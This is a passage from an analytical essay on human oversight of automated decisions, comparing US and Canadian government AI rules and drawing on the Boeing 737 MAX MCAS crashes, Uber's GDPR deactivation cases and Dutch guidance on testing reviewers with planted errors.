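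An American agency that wanted the same disability software would first have to test it in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. If the vendor kept the code and model secret, the agency could still run sample claims through the software and check the results. It would also write an impact assessment covering the data, the effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and the expected benefit compared with the existing process. Someone in the agency who had not helped develop the system would review the assessment. An official would then sign to accept the risk, which would make it harder to put all the blame on a caseworker later.

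Once the software was running, the agency would have to monitor it, take public feedback where appropriate, and offer claimants timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". It would also have to give operators periodic "training, assessment, and oversight" specific to the system. A planted-error test would be a good way to assess them, although a short quiz would probably satisfy the wording.

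### Pilots, waivers and the April 2026 deadline

Pilot programmes are exempt if they are small and short, the agency's chief AI officer has certified them, and people can opt in or out where possible. They must still follow the minimum practices where practicable.

The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system if complying would increase the overall risk to people's safety or rights, or if it would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The second ground could be read broadly. For example, an agency with a year's backlog of disability claims might argue that careful testing would delay payments to people who need them. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) also creates a conflict of interest by letting the same official who is supposed to "champion" the agency's AI goals grant waivers. As a check, the officer must justify each waiver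 in writing, report it to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that their high-impact systems followed the minimum practices. They must publish a summary and justification of each waiver, and of each decision that a system in a presumed high-impact category isn't high-impact, or state that they have none. Claimants can therefore look up an agency's exemptions, but the memo doesn't require the agency to publish its test results or impact assessments. If an agency reports no waivers, people outside government may still be unable to tell whether it tested its software thoroughly. Canada's practice of publishing the assessment and the peer review is better in this respect.

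### Final decisions, explanations and failures

Canada requires a human to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The American memo has no such rule for any system and requires only oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases". Under the memo, an agency could in principle refuse disability benefits automatically, with a human looking at the case only on appeal. OMB leaves this open because some safety mechanisms have to act before anyone could approve them, but that is a poor reason to automate benefit refusals, which can usually wait a day. The Canadian rule is clearer, though a hurried officer who confirms every refusal would still satisfy it. The 2024 draft adds that humans must review outputs for accuracy and appropriateness, but it sets no standard for that review.

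Neither government requires agencies to test explanations on the people who will receive them. Canadian peer reviewers look for evidence that the department has prepared explanations, but the guide doesn't mention asking claimants whether they understand them or can use them to spot an error. The American minimum practices don't require explanations, although other laws may require an agency to give reasons. The closest provision in the memo advises that agency policies should favour models that are "inherently more explainable, where possible". These gaps weaken the right of appeal, because a claimant who doesn't know that the software missed her second diagnosis can only say that she disagrees with the result.

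The American rules are stricter than the Canadian ones about systems that fail. If a high-impact system doesn't follow the minimum practices, the agency must safely discontinue it. The agency must also have a plan to stop using a system that performs poorly, and must stop for good if it can't reduce the risks properly. The system also needs a fail-safe where practicable. The Canadian draft requires monitoring and "corrective actions" but has no express duty to switch a system off. It also drops the section of the 2023 directive that said non-compliance could lead to any measure the Financial Administration Act allows.

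Enforcement in the United States, however, depends on the government itself. The Office of Management and Budget states that the memo creates no rights or obligations for the public, so a claimant who was refused couldn't use it to force an agency to turn off the software.

### Green's case against oversight mandates

Rules like these assume that the people assigned to oversee a system can do the job. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, disputes that they can. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents, including Canada's directive. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. None of those seven defined "meaningful" precisely.

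Green argues that all three approaches fail in practice. An agency can escape a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Giving that person real discretion may not help, because people are bad at telling when an algorithm is wrong. Police in London, for instance, believed that matches from a live facial recognition system were correct three times as often as they were. When American judges depart from risk scores, they often do so to detain defendants whom the tool recommended releasing. They also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

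Second, he argues that an oversight rule can make a bad system easier to adopt. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin both accepted the use of risk scores in sentencing because judges kept discretion over how to use them. If judges use that discretion badly, the safeguard that justified the scores fails, but the scores stay in use. The rule also lets the vendor and the agency shift responsibility to the employee who was free to override the score and didn't.

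The evidence for the first argument is strong but uneven. A judge who detains someone against the tool's advice may be more worried about a new crime than the tool's designers were, which is different from failing to spot an error. Green also acknowledges an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The evidence therefore suggests that an agency shouldn't assume its own staff can oversee an algorithm, but it doesn't show that people are unable to.

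### Evidence before adoption

Green proposes that government agencies be allowed to use algorithms with human oversight, but only after justifying in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all. The agency must also show evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. If the evidence is insufficient, the agency shouldn't use the algorithm. Otherwise, it publishes its justification and can launch only after public review and approval. Canada's published assessments resemble part of this process, but they don't require public approval or evidence about the people overseeing the algorithm.

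Perhaps the best reply is that, without the badly overseen software, the decisions would often be made by officials who perform badly. Suppose that officials working alone get 200 of 1,000 disability claims wrong, while the software alone gets 120 wrong. When officials review the software's decisions, they reverse 30% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. They correct 36 errors and introduce 88, which leaves 172 wrong decisions. Oversight has made the software's results worse, so Green's test would seem to forbid the system. But 28 fewer claimants would get a wrong decision than if officials worked alone.

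Green could answer that the total doesn't show who bears the errors. If the 88 new errors fell mainly on one ethnic group, the lower total would be a poor defence. The agency could also improve the review before launch, for instance by letting officials override the software only when they find a fact it missed.

The reply counts against making effective oversight a condition of every launch, but not against collecting the evidence, because the agency needs the test to know that the figure is 172 rather than 250. Public approval of each system would be slow and expensive, but this test needn't be. Before launch, officials could review several hundred old claims, each with the software's decision attached, for which the agency has since established the right answers. OMB's requirement that testing reflect real-world outcomes arguably calls for this already, since the outcome of a claim depends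 on what the official does with the software's decision. Canada could add the results to the documents that peer reviewers receive.

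## The Boeing 737 MAX: an override that failed in use

Aviation regulators already ask for something like the evidence that Green wants from government agencies. Before an airliner can carry passengers, its maker must show that pilots can counter a failure of its automatic controls without exceptional skill or strength. Boeing did this for the 737 MAX, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft in March 2017. Two of them then crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, flight-control software pushed the nose down and the pilots could not counter it. The software used fixed rules, not machine learning, but investigators documented in detail how Boeing had assessed the pilots' ability to override it.

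### How one sensor could push the nose down

The software is called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and farther forward. According to the FAA (2020), these engines make the control column feel lighter than regulations allow in some unusual manoeuvres, such as those close to a stall. MCAS compensates by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, so that the nose tends to drop and the column becomes heavier to pull.

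To detect these situations, MCAS used a sensor that measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The aircraft has two such sensors, but the original MCAS used only one on any given flight. If that sensor failed and showed a high angle, this could happen:

1. The pilots retracted the flaps after take-off while flying by hand, which made MCAS active.
2. MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second, by up to 2.5 degrees, which takes a little over nine seconds.
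3. A pilot pressed the electric trim switches on the control wheel to move the stabilizer back.
4. Five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down again, because the sensor still showed a high angle.

Boeing had originally limited each MCAS movement of the stabilizer to 0.6 degrees. It raised the limit in March 2016, a year before certification, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Boeing had also built a safer MCAS for an Air Force tanker. That version used at least two sensors and moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and pilots could deactivate it by pulling back on the column.

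### Three ways to fight back

Pilots of the MAX could pull on the column too, but this didn't stop MCAS, and the column became heavier as the stabilizer moved. In a simulator, Indonesian investigators found the column "too heavy" to move after two uncorrected MCAS activations. Pilots could override a single stabilizer movement with the trim switches, but using them also reset MCAS, so it could move the stabilizer again.

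The real stop control was a pair of cutout switches between the pilots, which disconnected the stabilizer's motor. They also disabled the electric trim switches, so the pilots had to adjust the stabilizer by turning a wheel by hand. At high speed, the air pressing on the stabilizer makes the wheel harder to turn. A crew that used the cutout switches before correcting the stabilizer could therefore have to hold the nose up by force while struggling to turn the wheel.

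### Three flights

Three crews faced this failure. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, uses the preliminary accident reports to describe their flights in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew flew to Jakarta in a plane whose left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's column shook for the whole flight, a warning that normally means a stall is near. After countering several movements, the crew turned off the motor with the cutout switches. When the captain turned it back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he turned the motor off again and continued with the manual wheel. According to the House committee's staff, a third pilot travelling in the spare cockpit seat had recognised what was happening and told the crew what to do. After landing, the captain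 reported some of the alerts but not the use of the cutout switches.

The next morning, Lion Air flight 610 took off in the same aircraft with a different crew. The column shook again, and the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes, so the first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's speed and altitude. The pilots countered MCAS's first two stabilizer movements, then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabilizer more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots didn't fully counter the last few movements, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

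The FAA then ordered a revised procedure requiring pilots to turn off the electric trim motor with the cutout switches and leave it off. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used the switches. Their left sensor had jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right one. The NTSB later concluded that a bird had most likely knocked off the sensor's vane. The captain had countered MCAS twice, but the aircraft was still out of trim when the crew cut the motor, and they had to keep pulling on the column. About 32 seconds before impact, someone made two brief nose-up inputs with the electric trim, which suggests that the crew had turned the motor back on. Five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabilizer again and the aircraft dived, killing all 157 people on board.

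### Many alerts and little explanation

Both accident crews received many alerts, but these were mostly about symptoms. In each accident, a faulty angle-of-attack sensor distorted the speed and altitude readings on its side, so the crew got warnings that the two sides' readings disagreed. A message that the angle-of-attack sensors disagreed would have pointed closer to the cause. Boeing had meant that message to be standard, but it worked only on aircraft whose airline had chosen an optional gauge.

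The Lion Air crews also lacked any description of MCAS. Boeing had asked for it to be removed from documents for airlines, according to the House committee's staff. The Indonesian investigators, quoted by The Independent, concluded that leaving MCAS out of manuals and training made it difficult for the crew to diagnose the problem. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reported that by the time of the second crash, Boeing had given airlines instructions, but regulators had not required formal training.

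### The four-second assumption

Boeing assumed that pilots would treat an unwanted MCAS movement as a "runaway stabilizer", a familiar failure with a memorised procedure, and respond within about four seconds. The Indonesian investigators gave the figure as three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. MCAS could move the stabilizer about 1.1 degrees in four seconds and the full 2.5 degrees in ten.

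The FAA's guidance supported such short response times, but an international panel of aviation authorities found no studies to back it. The panel also noted that pilots in real accidents may take much longer to respond (*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System*, 2019).

Boeing had its own evidence that some pilots might react too slowly. In 2012, it tested two pilots' responses to a runaway stabilizer during a tightening turn in a simulator. One, helped by good teamwork, reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic", which in certification means that deaths would be expected. An engineer asked colleagues whether they should assume that some pilots would be too slow. Six internal documents from 2015 to 2018 repeated the ten-second result, but the House committee's staff found no sign that Boeing had shared it with the FAA.

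FAA safety assessments rate failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the rating determines how much protection a system needs. Boeing rated unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", partly because it expected pilots to react quickly, and that rating did not require a second sensor. Green's warning about oversight also applies to aviation, since Boeing used a human override that it had barely tested to justify leaving out a technical safeguard.

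### What the simulator tests left out

To test how pilots would respond if MCAS activated by mistake, Boeing moved the simulator's stabilizer at the speed and for the time that MCAS would, but it didn't simulate the faulty sensor that might cause MCAS to do so. The pilots felt the column get heavier, saw the trim wheel turn and noticed the nose drop. Without the sensor fault, their columns didn't shake and no alerts warned of conflicting speed or altitude readings, so they had one clear problem to solve. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect a crew's response.

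Boeing also underestimated the danger of MCAS activating repeatedly. In June 2016, a test pilot noticed MCAS working against his attempts to trim the aircraft. Engineers discussed a faulty sensor and decided that no redesign was needed. Boeing later told the FAA that its engineers and test pilots had judged repeated activation "no worse than" a single one. That would be true if pilots fully corrected every movement. But if they reversed only 2 degrees of each 2.5-degree movement, five activations would leave the stabilizer 2.5 degrees out of position, as if they had ignored one. Pilots would also have to keep correcting the stabilizer while working out why their instruments disagreed.

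It is less clear what Boeing did after it gave MCAS more power in 2016. The NTSB notes that pilots evaluated the change in a motion simulator and that the rating stayed the same. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* reported that Boeing failed to redo its safety assessments. Either way, the rating still depended on the assumption that pilots would react quickly.

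### Could the crews have recovered?

Investigators disagreed about the second crash. Ethiopian investigators named only MCAS as the probable cause, according to Flightradar24. The NTSB replied that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures, and that Boeing had sent airlines information about MCAS four months before the crash.

The first Lion Air crew showed that the cutout switches could work. The FAA at first concluded from that flight that an average crew with no prior knowledge could handle the failure, but the flight was poor evidence for this because an average crew doesn't have a third pilot watching from behind. Of the three crews that faced the failure, only the one with this extra help landed safely. Showing that a crew could recover doesn't establish how often ordinary crews would, which is the useful thing to know before launch.

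### The changes before the aircraft flew again

Regulators grounded the MAX for about 20 months. In November 2020, the FAA allowed it to return to service with these changes, among others:

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| One faulty sensor could activate MCAS | The software compares both sensors and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they stay more than 5.5 degrees apart |
| MCAS acted again after each correction | MCAS can activate only once each time the angle becomes high |
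| Movements could add up until the column was no longer enough | A limit on total movement lets pilots hold level flight with the column alone |
| The sensor warning depended on an optional gauge | The warning works on every aircraft |
| Pilots knew little about MCAS | Pilots must complete ground and simulator training, including practice with the manual wheel |

The FAA did not want safety after a stabilizer failure to depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure. Most of the software changes therefore make an override unnecessary or less urgent, which is probably wiser than asking pilots to react faster.

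Regulators still tested how pilots responded to failures. Four airline crews, three American and one foreign, flew realistic simulator scenarios without being told which actions to take. Boeing chose seven scenarios based on how hard the failures were to detect and manage, and each crew flew at least four of them. One scenario involved a 40-degree sensor error, and another a vane torn off during take-off. These tests resembled the accidents much more closely than Boeing's earlier tests, but four crews are too few to estimate a failure rate. If half of all crews would get a procedure wrong, there is still a one in 16 chance that all four tested crews would get it right. The tests were better suited to finding design faults. The FAA also relied on analysis and more than 4,000 hours of company flight and simulator testing.

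Boeing also used a mock-up of the trim wheels to measure how much force pilots could apply. In a separate test, the FAA looked at a proposal to let pilots silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker. Pilots couldn't reach the breaker with their belts and harnesses properly fastened, and one had to leave his seat. Pulling a wrong breaker nearby could silence the warning while creating new hazards. The FAA rejected the proposal after 42 test runs.

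### What a realistic override test must reproduce

A test should introduce the fault where it would begin in real use. For the bank's loan model, this means putting the stranger's phone bill in the nurse's credit file and letting the system produce the score, the reasons and any warnings. Showing the officer only a wrong score would repeat Boeing's mistake, because the officer wouldn't see the misleading details that the fault would also produce.

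The fault should also persist after the first correction. Suppose the officer deletes the phone bill, but an overnight update from the credit bureau restores it and the system refuses the loan again. If the test ended when the officer clicked "approve anyway", testers would record this as a success. They should follow the case until the corrected decision has taken effect and stayed in place.

The people tested should be ordinary staff with their usual training, manuals and workload, and they shouldn't know which fault is coming. Testers should report the typical result and how many people were slow or failed. Boeing's documents described a four-second response as typical, although one of the two pilots in the 2012 test had needed more than ten seconds.

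### Where loans and benefits differ

The pilots knew within seconds that something was wrong but struggled to identify and correct the fault. A loan officer or benefits caseworker usually gets no such warning, because a wrong refusal looks much like a right one. Tests in those fields therefore need to focus on whether reviewers notice errors at all. Reaction time matters less there, since a bank can hold an application until the next day, whereas pilots must keep flying the aircraft while they diagnose the fault. People stopping a software agent in the middle of a task face time pressure more like the pilots'.

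Boeing's main repair, comparing two angle-of-attack sensors, is also harder to copy. The sensors should give nearly the same reading, so a large difference shows that something has failed. A bank could check the phone bill against a second credit bureau, but no instrument measures whether the nurse will repay. Two scoring models trained on the same past loans may agree and both be wrong.

Banks and benefits agencies have an advantage over Boeing because they can test reviewers on hundreds of old files without a flight simulator. Boeing tested two pilots, which could show that a slow reaction was possible but not how common it would be.

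## Uber's driver deactivations: when a human counts as having decided

Under EU data protection law, the legality of a decision can depend on whether a human took part in it. That can be hard to tell when software marks a driver as a fraudster and an employee clicks "confirm". In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 after finding that the company's software had deactivated drivers' accounts without human involvement.

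### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

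A human can therefore be involved before or after a deactivation. If an employee genuinely decides before a driver loses his account, the decision isn't solely automated and Article 22 doesn't prohibit it. If an exception lets the software decide alone, the driver can ask for a person to review the case afterwards. That review doesn't make the original deactivation a human decision, so companies can't treat the two kinds of involvement as interchangeable.

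They also can't just have a person click "confirm". According to *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the software's output without influencing the result doesn't count. Article 14 of the AI Act concerns how a provider designs a system, while Article 22 of the GDPR concerns how a company reached a decision about one person.

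### The €825 million fine

In 2020, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, complained to the CNIL, the French data protection authority, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026). The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, took over the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. It investigated deactivations between 2018 and 2022.

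Uber's software temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking needless detours to inflate fares or accepting trips without intending to complete them, according to Sterling's Reuters report on the decision of 17 August, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Low customer ratings could also lead to temporary deactivation, or permanent deactivation if they persisted, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions, in CNIL's words, and found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about them.

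Uber disputes part of this. It told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it didn't permanently deactivate those accounts without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. The last point contradicts the authority's finding on low ratings, so a court will probably have to settle what happened. But Uber's reply mostly doesn't address the temporary suspensions. A driver who rents his car by the week can lose a good part of his income in a short suspension, even if an employee later restores the account. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said a human being should have looked at the decisions "first", according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

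The company also calls the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021, which would come to about €6.5 million per driver. But that count covers only one year and excludes drivers the software suspended for suspected fraud, and the authority has not published a total. GDPR fines also depend on a company's size. The maximum is 4% of worldwide annual turnover, or about €1.78 billion for Uber on PPC Land's figures, so the fine was a little under half the maximum.

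Uber has stopped the violations and appealed, according to the European Data Protection Board, and no court has given a final ruling. PPC Land reports that in November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 to let companies fully automate a decision even where a human could have made it. That would seem to make the contract exception easier to use. Companies that rely on it would have more reason to ask whether their after-the-fact reviews work.

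### Two reviewers and a "purely symbolic act"

In the cases that led to fines, the authority found that no human had been involved. An earlier ruling dealt with a harder situation, in which Uber said two employees had reviewed each case. Four drivers had sued after Uber messaged them that it had permanently deactivated their accounts for fraud.

*Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, describes the process that Uber presented to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal. Software first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules. Two members of Uber's operational risk team then made the final decision, and internal protocols required them to analyse other facts besides the software's findings. As described, this is a stronger safeguard than the single loan officer in the bank example.

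On 4 April 2023, the court nevertheless ruled for three of the drivers. Uber hadn't explained how the employees influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that the company had contacted these drivers or heard their side. A lower court had accepted the reviews as genuine, but they were little more than a "purely symbolic act". That phrase is quoted by Fountain Court Chambers, whose barrister Jacob Turner advised the drivers' lawyer.

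The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed him before deactivating his account, which the court found enough to make human intervention plausible. An interview is better evidence of human intervention than a second signature, because a driver may know something that isn't in any file, such as that police had closed the bridge on his usual route. But the interviewer could have ignored everything he said. The court had to decide whether a human had taken part, and a company could pass that test even if its staff wrongly deactivated many honest drivers.

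The court also limited the GDPR's right to information about a decision's logic to solely automated decisions, as *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) explains. Drivers with that right could learn which factors the software had used and how heavily it weighted them, and the court rejected Uber's argument that trade secrets justified withholding everything. But genuine human involvement can remove both the prohibition on solely automated decisions and this right to an explanation. Metikoš objects that people still need an explanation when a human decides with crucial help from an algorithm. That seems right, since the fourth driver had as much reason as the others to want to know why the software had picked him out. Article 86 of the AI Act may fill part of the gap, though only for high-risk systems.

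In October 2023, a district court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply, in the case of two drivers, with the order the drivers had won that April, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay (Faragher, 2023, *Uber fined after 'robo-firing' drivers*).

### The Dutch guidance on meaningful intervention

Uber could have defended its reviews better with records of what the reviewers looked at, how long they took and how often they disagreed with the software. The Dutch authority published guidance in July 2025 on how to organise such reviews. According to the press release, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the guidance covers people, technology and design, process, and governance. The consultation draft from that March, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), gives questions and examples under the same four headings.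 The authority stressed in the draft that it wasn't a checklist, because so much depends on the decision.

According to the draft's part on human reviewers, software might treat a misplaced comma in an amount as a sign of fraud, or mark a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late on the day of a dental appointment. A reviewer can spot such mistakes only if she is allowed to consider facts that the software didn't use, and to ask for them if they are missing. The draft also calls for reviewers who understand roughly how the software reaches its results. If one person can't master both the software and the subject, a team can share the work. The authority doesn't assume that people always judge better than software, and notes that they may have biases that an algorithm lacks.

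Under technology and design, the authority warns that a risk score in red or the label "potential fraudster" at the top of a file can make someone look guilty before the reviewer has read anything. The authority suggests naming the particular suspicion instead of showing a general score, and mixing in randomly chosen people whom the software did not flag. Uber's reviewers could then no longer assume that a driver must have done something to come up for review.

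The process part covers timing, workload, support and reviewers' powers. The authority sets no minimum time per case but warns against daily targets that leave reviewers too little time. It gives the example of a manager who sees at once that an alert about poor performance concerns the wrong employee, but has never learned how to correct the system. Fear can also stop staff from making corrections. In the Polish job-seeker scheme, a trainer warned staff not to correct the algorithm's profiles "because the Ministry will check it".

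Governance means that the organisation, not the individual reviewer, stays responsible for the outcome. It should record the human role in its data protection impact assessment, the risk analysis that the GDPR requires for many systems of this kind. The authority had already recommended this for Article 22 in advice on legislation (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). The 2025 draft also advises organisations to test the algorithm together with its reviewers before deployment, to find out how long a review takes, what knowledge the reviewers lack and which relevant facts the software leaves out.

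This test comes closer to Green's demand for evidence than Canada's peer reviews do, because it includes the reviewers. But the authority recommends the test without setting a pass mark. An organisation could find that reviewers missed most errors, record this in its impact assessment, and still launch the system and use it, at least until somebody complained.

### A reviewer who thinks independently

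British parliamentarians have put more weight on independence. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) discusses a report on AI that the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published on 14 September 2026. The committee concluded that the mere presence of a human is "not enough to constitute meaningful human involvement". It wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government science adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

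The committee's recommendations aren't law, but its standard would be hard to meet in an ordinary deactivation queue. Both of Uber's risk employees could have had full authority to clear a driver and still started from the assumption that the software was right. One remedy is to show the reviewer the trip record without the fraud label and have her write down her conclusion before she sees the label. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens proposes a similar method in its draft, which it calls "cognitive forcing", to test whether there is enough room for human judgement. The remedy works better if the queue also contains drivers the software never flagged, since otherwise the reviewer knows that every file she opens was flagged.

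### What an override rate can reveal

The draft recommends monitoring how often reviewers reject the algorithm's output. The final guidance kept override rates as a metric, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). The authority calls the metric a starting point for further investigation, and a single override rate can support little more than that.

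Comparing reviewers' clearance rates within a team reveals more. Suppose a platform randomly assigns 500 flagged drivers to each of two reviewers, and one clears 60 of them (12%) while the other clears five (1%). Both groups should contain roughly the same share of honest drivers, and chance is very unlikely to produce such a large gap, so at least one reviewer must be getting many cases wrong. Somebody has to reread a sample of both reviewers' files to find out which.

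A change in the clearance rate over time can also be a warning. If reviewers clear 12% of flagged drivers in the first month and 2% in the sixth, and nobody has updated the software, the reviewers may have stopped reading the files.

### Planting errors in a deactivation queue

The draft's other check is a recurring test with planted errors. The authority likens it to mystery shopping, in which shops hire people to pose as customers and report on the service. The draft lists the test under post-launch monitoring, but a company can also run it before using the software on real accounts.

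Here is how a ride-hailing platform might do it. All the numbers in this design are illustrative, and none comes from the Dutch guidance.

| Feature of the test | Illustrative choice |
|---|---|
| Reviewers | 20, each working two ordinary shifts |
| Cases per reviewer | 80: 10 planted wrong flags, 10 flags known to be right, 60 old flags as filler |
| Time per case | 10 minutes on average |
| Pass mark for wrong flags | Reviewers clear at least 170 of 200, including at least 28 of 40 of each kind |
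| Pass mark for right flags | Reviewers wrongly clear no more than 12 of 200 |

The 200 wrong flags would cover five kinds of error, with 40 cases of each:

- Police had closed a road, so the driver had to make a detour, but the software's map showed the road as open.
- A GPS fault added several kilometres that the driver never drove.
- The file contains another driver's trips.
- The driver cancelled a series of trips because the passengers never turned up.
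- Passengers gave low ratings because of the fare, which the driver doesn't set.

As the Boeing case showed, testers should introduce each fault where it would really begin. For the closed road, they would change the map data and let the software produce the flag, the score and the misleading route picture. In some cases, the file should contain evidence that a careful reviewer can find. In others, such as some of the missing passengers, only the driver should be able to explain what happened. A tester would play the driver and answer if the reviewer made contact. This would show whether reviewers actually contact drivers, the step that persuaded the Amsterdam court.

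### Sample size and pass marks

Suppose the platform wants reviewers to catch more than 80% of wrong flags and tests them on 200. Catching 160 wouldn't be enough evidence, since a slightly weaker team could do that by luck. Reviewers need to catch 170, or 85%, before the platform can be 95% confident that their true rate is above 80%. A team with a true rate of 90% would almost always pass, but a team with a true rate of 85% would pass only about half the time, so the platform would need a larger test to show reliably that such a team is good enough.

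Each kind of error needs its own minimum score because the overall score can hide a serious weakness. Reviewers could catch every error of the other four kinds but only 10 of the 40 files with another driver's trips, and still reach 170. Forty cases are too few for a precise estimate, but they are enough to reveal a failure this large.

The calculation also assumes that the answers are independent. But three careless reviewers might account for most of the misses, which would make the result less certain than the 200 cases suggest. Testing 20 people on ten errors each is therefore better than testing two people on 100 each.

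The pass mark for correct flags prevents reviewers from passing by clearing everyone. If reviewers make 12 mistakes on 200 correct flags, the platform can be 95% confident that they wrongly clear fewer than 10% of drivers who cheated. As with the bank's overrides, whether that is good enough depends on how often the software is wrong.

If 50 of 1,000 flags are wrong, reviewers who perform exactly at the two limits, 80% and 10%, save 40 honest drivers and clear 95 cheats, so errors rise from 50 to 105. The platform might still prefer this, because wrongly losing one's income is much worse than an inflated fare that the platform can refund. But before it sees the test results, it should decide how many cleared cheats it will accept for each honest driver saved, or it will be tempted to choose a ratio that lets its system pass.

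### Time per case

Ten minutes is a guess, and the platform should replace it with a measurement. It could first let a few reviewers work without a time limit and record how long they need to find each kind of error. A GPS fault may take three minutes to find, and a call to a driver may take 25.

The test must give reviewers the workload they will have after launch. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each case gets through 40 in a shift of six hours and 40 minutes, so a platform with 1,000 flags a day needs 25 reviewers on duty. If it plans to hire only five, each will have two minutes per case, and a good test score at ten minutes per case would not show how well they will decide. The platform could instead flag fewer drivers, for instance by ignoring detours that added less than €2 to the fare.

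The test would take 40 reviewer shifts, plus time to prepare the cases, which is a modest expense for a company that can cut off people's income across Europe.

### What a failure should trigger

If reviewers fail the test before launch, the software may still flag drivers, but no flag should be able to lead to a deactivation. The platform can still withhold the disputed part of a fare while it investigates, which would usually do less harm than closing the account. If reviewers fail on only one kind of error, the platform could launch without the flags that produce it. For example, reviewers who miss the closed roads shouldn't yet decide detour cases.

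The platform then has to find the cause. If reviewers never opened the map, it may be hard to find on the screen. If they opened it, saw the closed road and still confirmed the fraud, more training on maps won't help, and the platform should ask whether they feel free to disagree with the software. After fixing the problem, the platform needs to test reviewers again with new cases, because they will remember the old ones and tell their colleagues.

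Reviewers know they are being tested in a pre-launch trial, so the platform should repeat the test during live work by planting errors in the files of invented drivers. With 20 reviewers, one planted error each per week would give 200 in ten weeks and still be rare enough that reviewers wouldn't expect one in any particular file.

A failure at this stage is more serious, because real drivers have been going through the same reviews. The platform should stop deactivations of the affected kind and reopen those that reviewers have confirmed since the last passed test. It should also restore the accounts of drivers it finds were honest and compensate them for lost income, because retraining the reviewers would help only future drivers.

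Managers will be tempted to use the scores to discipline individual reviewers. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm, and says they shouldn't be punished for a mistake. A reviewer who fears for her job may clear every doubtful driver during test weeks, or confirm every flag if managers watch wrongful clearances more closely. It would be safer to report the team's result and give each reviewer private feedback on the errors she missed.

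A poor score wouldn't by itself prove that a company's decisions were solely automated under Article 22, since a reviewer can think hard about a case and still get it wrong. But it would make it difficult to argue that the reviews protected anyone. In Amsterdam, Uber lacked evidence that its two employees could change the result when the software was wrong, and a good score would have provided it. To defend a particular deactivation, Uber would still need a record of what the employees did in that driver's case.

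## Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County: how staff use an override

Unlike Uber, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has some evidence that its reviewers could change a wrong result. Since August 2016, its child-welfare staff have used software that scores reports of suspected neglect or abuse, and early on a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Researchers later worked out the correct scores and checked whether the wrong ones had misled staff.

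### From a phone call to a score

Suppose a teacher phones the county's hotline because a nine-year-old keeps coming to school hungry and says his mother sleeps all day. A call screener writes down the allegation, checks the names against county records and adds anyone else in the household. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool then gives the report a score from 1 to 20. The screener and her supervisor decide whether to send an investigator or close the report.

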